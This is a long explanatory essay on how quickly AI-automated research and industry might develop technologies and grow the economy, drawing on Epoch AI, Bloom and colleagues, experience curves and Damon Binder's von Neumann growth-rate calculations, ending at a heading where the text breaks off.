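In its July 2026 essay, Epoch AI complains that people have thought much more about how capable AI might become than about how hard particular technologies would be to develop. A nuclear weapon is presumably much harder to develop than an axe, but few people have tried to place Dyson swarms or extremely dangerous biological weapons on the same scale.

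Epoch AI proposes choosing a technology, stating assumptions about AI, and then estimating the time or resources needed to develop the technology. The technology must be concrete, for example a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The assumptions might be that each AI system can replace a remote worker while using the computing power of one H100, a chip common in AI data centres. They could also cover the number of systems, their speed and their machinery.

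In reply to the objection that the proposed work has already been done, Epoch AI says that most existing work predicts economic growth, which is a poor guide to when a given technology will arrive. World output could rise a hundredfold before anyone set out for another star, and the measured growth rate could fall under full automation. Others have pointed to fast-multiplying organisms such as fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. These examples show that physical things can grow very fast, but not that AI-run industry would. Exploratory engineering, which works out from known physics whether and how people could build a future technology, comes closest to the proposal but usually makes no explicit assumptions about AI. The only public exception Epoch AI can think of is Damon Binder's work on how fast robots could expand solar power.

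A second objection is that the future is too uncertain for such studies to be useful. Epoch AI replies that some past exploratory engineering anticipated real technologies by decades, though it concedes that it picked successful examples. It also argues that exploratory engineering is easier than forecasting a date, because the aim is to show that a plausible route exists, given enough resources.

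The third objection is that nobody can model a mind much smarter than their own. Epoch AI's answer is to model a weaker one. If a billion AI systems, each as good as the top human experts at nearly all mental tasks, could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter systems surely could too. A successful plan for the weaker systems therefore sets an upper limit on how long the smarter ones would need. But if no plan works for the weaker systems, the smarter ones might still find a way. Epoch AI says only that a negative result would help people identify which abilities they disagree about.

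The essay does not settle whether thinking or physical work sets the pace, and its procedure could support either answer.

### Could AI shrink the delay?

People who expect fast progress can accept the formula for irreducible delay and argue that AI would reduce *s*. In a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asks how anyone could be confident that nothing could speed up or get around most of Amodei's bottlenecks. That is a fair challenge to anyone who treats today's waiting times as permanent. But speeding up a step is not enough for a hundredfold gain, which requires removing almost all of the delay.

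Running experiments in parallel helps most when they do not depend on one another. If a laboratory needs to test a hundred materials for a month each, a hundred test rigs reduce eight years of work to a month. It helps much less when each result determines the next experiment. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in sequence, each with two possible results. A rich enough laboratory could run each experiment alongside both of the experiments that might follow it. It would then finish two steps per round, halving the project's duration with 15 experiments instead of 10. To finish in a single round, it would need 1,023. Each further step completed in the same round roughly doubles the number of experiments, so progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's unfavourable model. Even this is impossible if one experiment needs a material or machine that the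 previous one produces.

Choosing better experiments reduces some of this waiting by removing whole steps. If half the waiting in the ten-year project above comes from tests that a better scientist would have skipped, *s* falls to 0.1 and the limit doubles from 5 to 10. The possible gain depends on how much of the present waiting is due to poor choices, which probably varies widely between fields.

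Simulation can replace an experiment with computing, as AlphaFold does for some measurements of protein shape. This works where scientists already have an accurate theory or a lot of data. AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory results, but a new branch of engineering may have few. Even with an accurate theory, a simulation can predict a chaotic system only for a limited time ahead.

Redesigning the project may do more than any of these. Amodei suggests that AI could develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or build instruments to collect the missing data. The formula would then apply to a different project with a smaller *s*. But researchers would first have to validate the new method, and they would need some animal experiments to check whether results in a dish predict what happens in an animal.

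Engineers could shorten some tests of a near-light-speed spacecraft, but perhaps not all. A test flight to the nearest star would take more than four years, and its radio report would take another four to come back. They could instead fire dust at a shield in a laboratory, then fly a prototype for a few light-hours and learn within days whether it survived. A fault that develops only after years in flight would still take years to appear, unless they found a reliable way to speed up the wear.

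## What the record of research shows

Over the past century, research effort has grown much faster than the pace of technological progress. That history gives some evidence on how far extra thinking can replace experiments, production and time.

### The falling productivity of research

The estimate of 3.1 for β, the growth-equation exponent that measures how quickly progress gets harder, comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that higher pay does not count as more research. Research productivity is constant if the same number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth, but Bloom and colleagues found it falling in every case they examined.

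The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The number grew by a steady 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research at the end as at the start. The writer Jason Crawford explains why in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*. Early chipmakers could make progress by mechanising steps that people did by hand. Chipmakers now work with features a few nanometres across, where the randomness of single atoms spoils the pattern and electrons leak through the transistors.

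Crop yields also kept rising only because research effort grew. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted the years of life saved as death rates from heart disease and various cancers fell, and found that research productivity had declined by factors of 1.2 to 25.3. For the American economy as a whole, they calculate that research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep growth steady.

These declines differ greatly in how much they matter. Research effort on chips doubled about every ten years, and in that time the transistor count doubled five times. Each doubling therefore needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before, which a growing industry could easily afford. With β at 3.1, each doubling of the technology level of the whole economy needs 8.6 times as many. (A doubling of economy-wide productivity is worth far more than a doubling of transistors, so the gap partly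 reflects the choice of units.)

### What counts as an idea

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that these results depend on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold over the same period. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues count added years of life rather than percentage growth, because life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues argue that if the definition of an idea always makes the flow of ideas look steady, any increase in researchers will look like a fall in their productivity.

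This is a good objection to the word "ideas", and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. It matters less for forecasts of growth, because doubling times depend on the exponential growth rate. On either definition of an idea, chipmakers needed 18 times the research to get the same percentage growth.

A more serious difficulty is that individual fields yield fewer advances as they age, while new fields may open just as fast. Studying only mechanical calculators, for example, would have taught someone little about the future of computing. Bloom and colleagues therefore also rely on total factor productivity for the whole economy, but that measure reflects much besides invention, such as how well firms are organised and where investors put their money.

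*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) looks separately at how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth, using patents matched to American firms from 1977 to 2021. Research spending tripled over that period, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But firms produced more patents per dollar of research, including more heavily cited and breakthrough patents. When a firm spent 1% more on research, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and by 0.48% near the end. If those ratios held for large changes, ten times the spending would have produced 1.8 times the patents in the 1970s and three times the patents in the 2010s.

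They also found that firms whose patents grew faster had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this link had not weakened. Other factors reduced growth. One, they suggest, may be that firms now gain less from each other's ideas. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) reports a compatible result for American manufacturing, where the returns to research rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but new ideas seem to have made rivals' technology obsolete sooner.

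Patents cover only some ideas, and patent quality and the causes of a firm's success are hard to measure. Still, the disagreement matters for AI. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, notes that if the main problem is a lower return per researcher, adding a vast number of researchers is the right remedy. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI might produce inventions even more readily than Bloom's figures suggest, but do less for economic growth because something else is limiting that growth.

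### Why a slowdown and a surge both fit

Research productivity can fall without growth stagnating. Crawford points out that ideas have been getting harder to find since the Stone Age, yet growth has sped up over the long run. People became better at finding ideas because there were more researchers, with better education and better tools.

The future pace of technological progress depends on research effort. The figures here use the growth equation with β = 3.1 and no duplication of work (λ = 1). If research effort doubles every 13 years, technology grows about 1.7% a year and doubles every 40 years. If effort then stops growing, perhaps because the population levels off, the growth rate halves within 19 years and the next doubling of technology takes about 140 years.

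Suppose AI suddenly raises research effort a hundredfold, and effort then stays at that level. Technology doubles in less than a year and a half. The next doubling takes about 12 years, and the one after that a century. Twenty years after the increase, technology has made nearly 90 years of ordinary progress, but growth has fallen slightly below its old rate.

Shortages of equipment would probably make the real surge smaller, and to keep progress fast, research effort would have to go on growing fast.

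### Experience curves

Costs also fall as manufacturers gain experience. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright described a regularity in aircraft production that people now call Wright's law or the experience curve: unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, which is the total number of units ever made. In symbols,

cost = B x^(−w)

where *x* is cumulative production, *B* is a constant and *w* sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling multiplies cost by 2^(−*w*), so if *w* is 0.32, cost falls by 20%. At that rate, cutting the cost to a tenth takes a little over ten doublings, by which time cumulative production has grown about 1,300-fold.

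*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law and five other rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. It fitted each rule to the data before a given past date and compared the forecasts with what followed. Wright's law did best. A generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of how much is produced, did nearly as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly ahead.

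Forecasts of this kind soon become imprecise. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an expected error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

Over the life of a civilisation, though, even an ordinary experience curve implies huge improvements. The world's past output amounts to less than a century of production at today's rate. A million years at that rate would therefore multiply cumulative output more than ten-thousandfold. If costs fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, they would drop about twentyfold. If industry also grew a thousandfold by using much more of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the drop would be about 180-fold. The Sun's total output is about two billion times what the Earth intercepts, and a further expansion by that factor would add 31 doublings and cut costs by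 another factor of 1,000.

Well before then, physical limits would stop many technologies from improving, and none of the 62 data series covers more than 39 years. The extrapolation is some reason to doubt that a civilisation would get stuck for lack of resources while its technology was still primitive, but not to expect rapid progress, since much of the improvement comes from a million years of production.

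### Units, time or thought

How much AI could speed up this kind of learning depends on what causes it. Costs might fall because people learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, because researchers keep improving the product, or because advances arrive from other industries over time.

These explanations are hard to separate because production and research usually both grow over time. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g* and cost falls exponentially at a rate *m*, then Wright's law holds automatically, with *w* = *m*/*g*. Nagy and colleagues credit this point to Sahal. They found that this relation fitted their data closely and that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

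The two laws would give different forecasts if production suddenly sped up. When Nagy and colleagues wrote, the production of solar panels was doubling about every three years. If it had started to double every year, Wright's law would have predicted that costs would fall three times as fast, while Moore's law would have predicted no change in their rate of decline. The database contained too few such breaks to show which law was right.

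Nagy and colleagues found that a rule based on annual production, which reflects economies of scale, made worse short-term forecasts than Wright's law. This suggests that experience contributes something beyond scale, but it does not separate the effect of experience from that of research, because both accumulate.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright studied the manufacture of a fixed design. Labour costs fell as workers became familiar with the process and got better tools. Improvement also comes from new designs, which probably depend more on thought. In the case of chips, it is hard to believe that all the improvement came from making more transistors and none from an 18-fold increase in research.

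If people learn to cut costs mainly by making units, AI cannot learn those lessons before someone has made the units. A tenfold fall in cost would still take about ten doublings of cumulative production, although automated factories might complete them faster. The doublings would take 31 years at a rate of one every three years, or ten months at one a month. If production instead mostly funds research, AI researchers could achieve much of the cost reduction before the factories had expanded at all.

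Rocket launches probably involve both kinds of learning. *From Sputnik to Starship* uses an experience curve to project that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if the payload sent to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year. If cumulative payload grows at that rate too, cost must fall by roughly 60% with each doubling, compared with 20% in the example above. Reusable boosters, which are a new design, probably explain much of the recent fall, so the projection assumes that engineers will keep finding redesigns about as good.

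### Mathematics, software and the laboratory

Mathematics needs almost no equipment, so abundant thinking should show its effects there first. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. Later that year, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results, each solving an open problem or making substantial progress on one. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would take roughly $2,000 of computing.

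That is only about $200 a problem, but the figure leaves out the cost of training the model and the work of the people who prepared the manuscripts with its help. OpenAI also selected the ten results, so they do not show how often the model fails.

Someone must also check that a proof is correct and new. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, says that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive credited GPT-5 with solving ten open problems, when it had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Once proofs are easy to find, expert checking may become the slowest step. Computers can do some of the checking if the model writes its proofs in a formal language.

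Software resembles mathematics in that a programmer or an AI can usually test code within seconds. But it takes longer to find out whether a program works with other systems and whether anyone wants it, so the amount of code written is a poor measure of progress.

Invention may already have moved towards fields that need less machinery. In Fort and colleagues' data, manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s. Firms in information, management and professional services had 66% by then. But a firm's industry is only a rough guide to what it invents, since a company may design hardware and pay someone else to make it.

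Biology and medicine involve long delays that cannot be shortened, but extra effort still seems to have helped. Guzey and colleagues estimate that medical research effort grew 4.2-fold while the yearly percentage gain in life expectancy from that research grew 2.2-fold. Over a longer period, the link is much weaker. American life expectancy rose by 0.38 years per year in the first half of the twentieth century, but by only 0.18 between 1950 and 2010, when there was far more medical research. Neither comparison shows what AI could do in a laboratory, because people did both the thinking and the bench work in each case.

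A field can depend on the physical world and still advance quickly. Chipmaking uses some of the most elaborate machinery ever built, and it improved by 35% a year for four decades. But its factories, sales and research all grew together, so its record cannot show how quickly a leap in thinking alone would have improved it.

### The record of exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineering tests how far thought can get before anyone builds anything. Epoch AI cites two successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out which fuels could take a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. He used the equation

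Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δ*v* is the speed the rocket gains, *u* is the speed of its exhaust, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are its masses with and without fuel. Escaping the Earth's gravity takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. With gunpowder, whose exhaust leaves at roughly 1 kilometre per second, the rocket would have to start out at about 70,000 times its final mass. With liquid hydrogen and oxygen, at about 4.4 kilometres per second, it would need only 13 times.

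About 19 years before the first one was launched, Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites that would each stay above a fixed point on the equator. He proposed using three of them to relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world.

In both cases a few well-established laws of physics were enough to show that the idea could work, but engineers still had to develop engines, pumps and guidance systems, and test them until they stopped failing. Some of the 41 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper were spent on further thinking, which AI might have shortened, and some on waiting for better materials or for a government willing to pay. The dates alone do not show how long each took.

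These successes are hand-picked, however. Exploratory engineers have also described molecular nanotechnology and the emulation of human brains, and nobody has yet built either. The designs may be flawed, or the tools to build them may just not exist yet.

How impressive two successes are depends on whether there were three proposals or 300. For a fair test, someone would have to list every detailed proposal from a given period and count how many worked, how many ran into a physical obstacle and how many nobody tried. To learn about speed, they would also need to record how long each successful design took to build, and how much of that time the engineers spent waiting for parts, tools and test results.

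## How fast today's industry could reproduce itself

Under full automation, slow workforce growth would no longer hold back the economy, because factories would build the machines that do the work. If technology stood still, the economy's maximum growth rate would depend on how much equipment each industry needs, which materials go into that equipment, and how soon it wears out.

### The von Neumann growth rate

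The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest balanced growth an economy can sustain when it reinvests all its output. Growth is balanced when every industry grows at the same rate. This maximum is called the von Neumann growth rate.

A simple model economy makes only steel and machines. In a year, each machine can either produce 10 tonnes of steel or use 10 tonnes to build one new machine. Ore is free and nothing wears out. With 100 machines, the economy grows fastest when 50 make steel and 50 build machines. The first 50 then produce 500 tonnes a year, exactly what the other 50 need to build 50 new machines. The growth rate is 0.5 a year, and the economy doubles in about 1.4 years if each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished.

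Any other split is slower. With 80 machines in the workshop, the 20 in the steelworks produce only 200 tonnes of steel, enough for 20 new machines. With 80 in the steelworks, the workshop has plenty of steel but can build only 20 machines. An economy that starts with the wrong mix has to correct it before it can grow at full speed.

If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, ten of the 50 new machines are replacements, and the growth rate falls to 0.4 a year. Suppose each machine also needs a robot to operate it, a robot takes a quarter as much steel and workshop time as a machine, and the two wear out together. The economy can then build only 40 pairs a year. Ten of them replace worn-out pairs, so the economy grows at 0.3 a year and doubles in 2.3 years.

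For an economy with many industries, the calculation becomes

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here *x* lists the yearly output of every industry. For each unit of an industry's output, *A* gives the goods it uses up, *D* gives the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and *B* gives the stock of equipment it needs. The von Neumann rate is the value of *g* at which the equation balances with every industry producing something.

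### Binder's calculation

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) solved this equation for 398 sectors of the American economy. He used the government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, along with data on about $34 trillion of equipment, buildings and public infrastructure. He assumed that robots and AI replace all the workers and that every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods.

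The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that in 1945 Leontief used them to project US steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. This is only mild support for the method, because it has not been tested at the growth rates Binder considers.

Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although a child-sized model sells for about $13,500. A robot working around the clock does the work of about four full-time employees. At $30 an hour, its labour is worth about $260,000 a year, so a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks.

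For computing, Binder relies on an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that 10¹⁵ operations a second is plausibly enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could then replace about 130 workers. (Binder says it would pay for itself in about a week, but at his figure of $70,000 a year per worker it would take 17 days.)

In the central case, factories run day and night with normal stops for maintenance. The economy grows at 0.79 a year and doubles in 10 to 11 months. If factories kept their present hours, the rate would be 0.56 and the doubling time about 15 months. Other rich countries give similar results. Using coarser tables, and assuming free labour and present hours, Binder finds rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. (He sets aside Britain and Ireland because of problems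 with their data.)

The present economy grows much more slowly than it could because it consumes about four-fifths of its output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction nearly 20% instead of 5%.

Robots and data centres together would make up less than 2%, so their cost has a limited effect on the growth rate. Free labour would raise the rate only from 0.79 to 0.85 per year. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the rate would fall to 0.46 per year, a doubling time of 18 months.

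A tenfold increase may be too small a test for computing, because Carlsmith's plausible range for what it takes to match a brain spans a factor of 10,000. If his central estimate lies in the middle of that range, the requirement could be 100 times what Binder assumes. A server would then replace 1.3 workers and take nearly five years to pay for itself.

The calculation also depends on full automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone could move to that task. That would take about five years at a growth rate of 0.59 a year, the rate he reaches after allowing for depletion and delays.

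### Ores, oil and waiting

Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer deposits. Copper is the tightest constraint among the bulk metals. Nearly all of the 800 million tonnes mined so far is still in use, so doubling the world's machines and buildings would require mining about as much again. Copper ore averaged about 2% metal in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today. After one doubling of the economy, miners would be working ore with about 0.37% copper and would need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of copper as they do today.

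If the economy were ten times its present size, copper ore would contain only about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains that miners can sort from the rest of the rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers could use aluminium instead of copper in most wiring. Binder also calculates that realistic increases in the cost of metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small industry.

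Oil is a more serious problem. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly another 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that building an economy twice the present size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and one five times the present size 2,500 to 3,500 billion. At a growth rate of 0.79 a year, an economy grows fivefold in about two years, so an oil-based economy could not sustain that rate for long. Natural gas would last for about three doublings and coal for much longer, but burning them on that scale would severely damage the climate.

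Construction time also slows growth, because a half-built factory produces nothing. In a simple model of this effect, capital would grow at a rate *r* if it started work at once, but each new piece waits τ (tau) years. The actual growth rate *g* then satisfies

g = r e^(−gτ)

With *r* at 0.79, a six-month wait reduces growth to 0.59, and a two-year wait reduces it to 0.37. Doubling *r* while keeping the two-year wait would raise growth only to 0.54. Better machines therefore help less and less unless builders also shorten the wait.

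The average wait is about half the construction time, since builders install materials gradually. Binder assumes a wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures, the latter corresponding to a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

The table shows how each allowance changes the result when factories run day and night.

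| Allowance added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Poorer ores and dearer energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Waiting time | 0.59 | 14 months |

These rates assume that the economy reinvests everything it produces, so any consumption would lengthen the doubling times.

### Rebuilding the economy for growth

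No existing economy has the mix of industries that these rates require. The United States is unbalanced, like the example economy with 80 of its 100 machines in the steelworks, because it produces too many consumer goods and services and too few machines.

Binder first estimates the length of the transition with a simple formula. Investors divert a share *i* of the old economy's output into an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate *g*. If producing a dollar of output a year takes *k* dollars of capital, the automated sector matches the old economy after

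t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/i)

years. Take *g* as 0.6 and *k* as 3. If investors divert 13% of output, roughly the share that the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, the automated sector catches up in 4.5 years. If they divert only 0.1%, it takes 12.5 years. Cutting the initial investment 130-fold costs only eight years, because most of the growth comes from the automated sector's own output.

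He then models the transition in more detail, with 71 industries and household consumption held at its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Power and other utilities are the slowest of the essential industries to double, since they are already large and need a lot of equipment. If factories run day and night and new plants start work at once, utilities double in 2.4 years, double again 1.4 years later and a third time 1.1 years after that. At present factory hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years.

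Allowing for construction time and some growth in consumption, Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. Dismantling offices and shops to reuse their parts would save a few months at most, because people are still using most buildings and few of the rest would help make machines.

Even the slower schedule assumes a planner who always invests in the right industry and robots that work well from the first day. Real investors would make mistakes. But industry may already have shifted towards automation by the time AI can do all the work, which would shorten the transition.

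In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. The person who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair, since the von Neumann rate is by definition a maximum.

### Faster methods already known

Manufacturers chose today's methods when labour was expensive and capital cheap. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap and capital expensive, so other known methods might work better. Binder considers four changes.

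The most secure change is to stop building things that only human workers need, such as offices and drivers' cabs. If construction times also fall to the fastest yet achieved, the growth rate is 0.88 a year. The rate rises to about 1.3 a year if industry also runs every plant nearly as well as the best ones, builds cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and uses more robots in place of specialised machinery.

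Cheap, short-lived equipment makes sense when an economy doubles every year. Over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, the economy would grow a billionfold, so the machine would be a negligible part of it for almost all of that time. How much cheaper short-lived equipment could be is uncertain. For his most optimistic case, Binder uses limits for each type of equipment that the language model Claude estimated without any measurements to base them on.

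Old production methods could also help industry reproduce itself faster. Binder finds that the American economy's von Neumann rate, assuming free labour, has more than halved since 1947. Over that period, manufacturers replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed for each unit of output. With cheap robots to do the work, a labour-intensive steel mill from 1947 might allow faster growth than a modern one.

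Binder lets the model choose among methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 products that he can compare across those years. The growth rate is 1.12 a year with only the safest comparisons and without offices and the like. It reaches 1.7 to 1.8 with all 97 products, better management and short-lived equipment. His central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

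The lower end of that range is easier to believe because it rests mainly on products that Binder can measure in tonnes or kilowatt-hours. The upper end depends on comparisons of inflation-adjusted sales and on the more doubtful assumptions about equipment. Binder has not recalculated how quickly the faster economy would deplete its resources.

### An all-electric economy

An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because solar farms and nuclear plants need more capital. With the costs projected for 2030, Binder gets growth rates of 0.50 a year for an economy powered entirely by nuclear energy and 0.45 for one powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage. These rates leave out waiting time, and the simple formula for it, fitted to his other results, suggests that the solar figure would fall to about 0.40, a doubling time of 21 months. Four hours of storage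 would not last the night, as Binder accepts, so a reliable solar economy would probably grow more slowly still.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the comparison for an economy that has already got rid of its offices and other facilities for people. With present energy sources it grows at 1.15 a year and doubles in about seven months. With solar power and electric versions of all its processes, it grows at 0.48 and takes over 17 months. (Both figures seem to leave out waiting time, since the same economy with present energy sources managed only 0.88 when Binder included it.)

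The difference comes from how long each industry takes to produce enough to replace its own capital. Machine-tool makers need about a month. Solar power generation needs nearly 1.6 years, so the whole economy cannot grow faster than 0.64 a year, however efficient its other industries are. Many of the faster methods in the previous section would do little to speed up growth in an all-electric economy unless engineers also learned to build solar farms with much less energy and material, as Binder proposes.

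The all-solar figure is uncertain. The first part of the series gives a rate of 0.61 for solar panels without batteries at 2023 costs. The fourth part gives a lower rate for an economy that should grow faster, which suggests the result is sensitive to how Binder estimates the capital cost of solar power.

### A tenfold gain before the robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which they argue could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace human physical labour, and automated factories using current physical technology could double in number in about a year. The third stage depends on nanotechnology.

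Their second stage agrees well with Binder's result, but this only moderately supports either one, because both assume full automation and current physical technology.

The first stage is harder to reconcile with Binder's model. Running every American plant around the clock would roughly double the output of existing equipment, judging by the rise in his free-labour growth rate from 0.61 to 1.38. The remaining factor of about five in a tenfold gain would have to come from new equipment or better methods. But in his model, utilities take almost five years to grow eightfold, even with full automation and no construction delays. A tenfold gain in "a few years", with people still doing the manual work, therefore requires AI to find much better ways of using workers and machines. Binder's calculation deliberately excludes improvements in technology.

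### How fast robot production is growing

Robot makers still produce far fewer robots than an industrial explosion would need. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI (Denain and Rivière, 2026), gives these estimates.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
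| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Raising humanoid robot production from 16,000 to 10 million a year would take 9.3 doublings. That would take less than five years if production doubled every six months, and more than nine if it doubled every year. Denain and Rivière doubt that the six-month pace will last, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. The slow growth in robotic arms is weak evidence that robot production must grow slowly, because current arms can do only a limited range of tasks and their makers have had little reason to expand as fast as they physically could.

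Denain and Rivière therefore look at what happened when demand surged. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. From such cases they conclude that a demand shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Their full list of cases ranges more widely, from about 1.2 for small drones after Russia's invasion of Ukraine to more than 4 for American synthetic rubber.

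Precision gears called reducers, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, would be the first component to run short. Each humanoid needs six reducers of one common type, and the world makes about 3 million of that type a year. That would be enough for 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times present output, if no one else bought any. But manufacturers can expand production, since reducers do not need the cleanrooms or extreme precision of chipmaking.

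Factories would take longer. A new one takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière calculate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. This assumes that a factory can make 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, a figure based on one company's target for its plant. That plant now produces between a fortieth and a twelfth of its target.

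Denain and Rivière think that if demand soars at the end of 2027, producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million is plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Binder's model has about 20 million robots in use four years after full automation. He considers the two projections broadly comparable, but they match well only if reducer production expands aggressively and factories open on schedule.

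The projections also rest on different assumptions. Denain and Rivière leave human managers and workers in charge and mostly set aside robots that build robots, the process that makes Binder's economy grow so fast. Their numbers are therefore a better guide to the first few years than to the later doubling time.

### Would chips hold everything back?

A reader commenting on the first part of Binder's series expected advanced chipmaking to be the main bottleneck and thought doubling it every year with current technology could be difficult. Chip plants are extremely complex and take a long time to equip. The reader still did not expect this to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion.

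Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that semiconductors make up only a small share of the capital a fast-growing economy would need, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost. If chip plants take longer to build, the economy can start more of them. He also distinguished between how fast the economy could grow with today's industries and how fast it could grow after they had adjusted. His first calculation covers only growth after the adjustment.

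The reader answered that everything depends on whether a huge increase in spending can expand such a complicated industry quickly enough, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling rather than the first. Another commenter wondered whether the problem might affect only the most advanced chips, which require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Makers of older types of chip might be able to expand much faster.

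An industry can make up a small share of costs and still be slow to grow, so chips could still be a bottleneck. Binder's model includes the need for chips but assumes that enough investment will always expand their production in proportion. His capital data are also too coarse to show whether chips are a bottleneck. They cover only about 70 broad industries, so chip plants get the same ratio of capital to output as the wider industry they belong to. Binder concedes that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

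He later gave each industry its own delays, including 90 days to process an advanced wafer, and the overall growth rate barely changed. But he left out the long waits for some equipment, reasoning that they come from queues rather than from the work itself. This omission could matter a great deal for chipmaking equipment, because new suppliers can shorten the queue only after they learn to build some of the most intricate machines in the world.

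The number of chips needed also depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. At Binder's central estimate, ten million robots would need about 2.7 million AI chips. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, they would need about 270 million. Binder acknowledges that growth could slow considerably if computing were 1,000 times as expensive as he assumes, but he does not expect such costs to last, because the price of running AI systems keeps falling.

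## How far better technology could shorten the doubling time

The doubling times of about a year are based on methods that factories use now or used in the past. Binder doubts that technology would stay the same for more than a few doublings, because by then AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones and would have invented better methods. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, published in June 2026, he works out how fast energy production, the slowest industry in his model, could grow with equipment that known physics allows but nobody yet makes at scale.

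### Energy payback time

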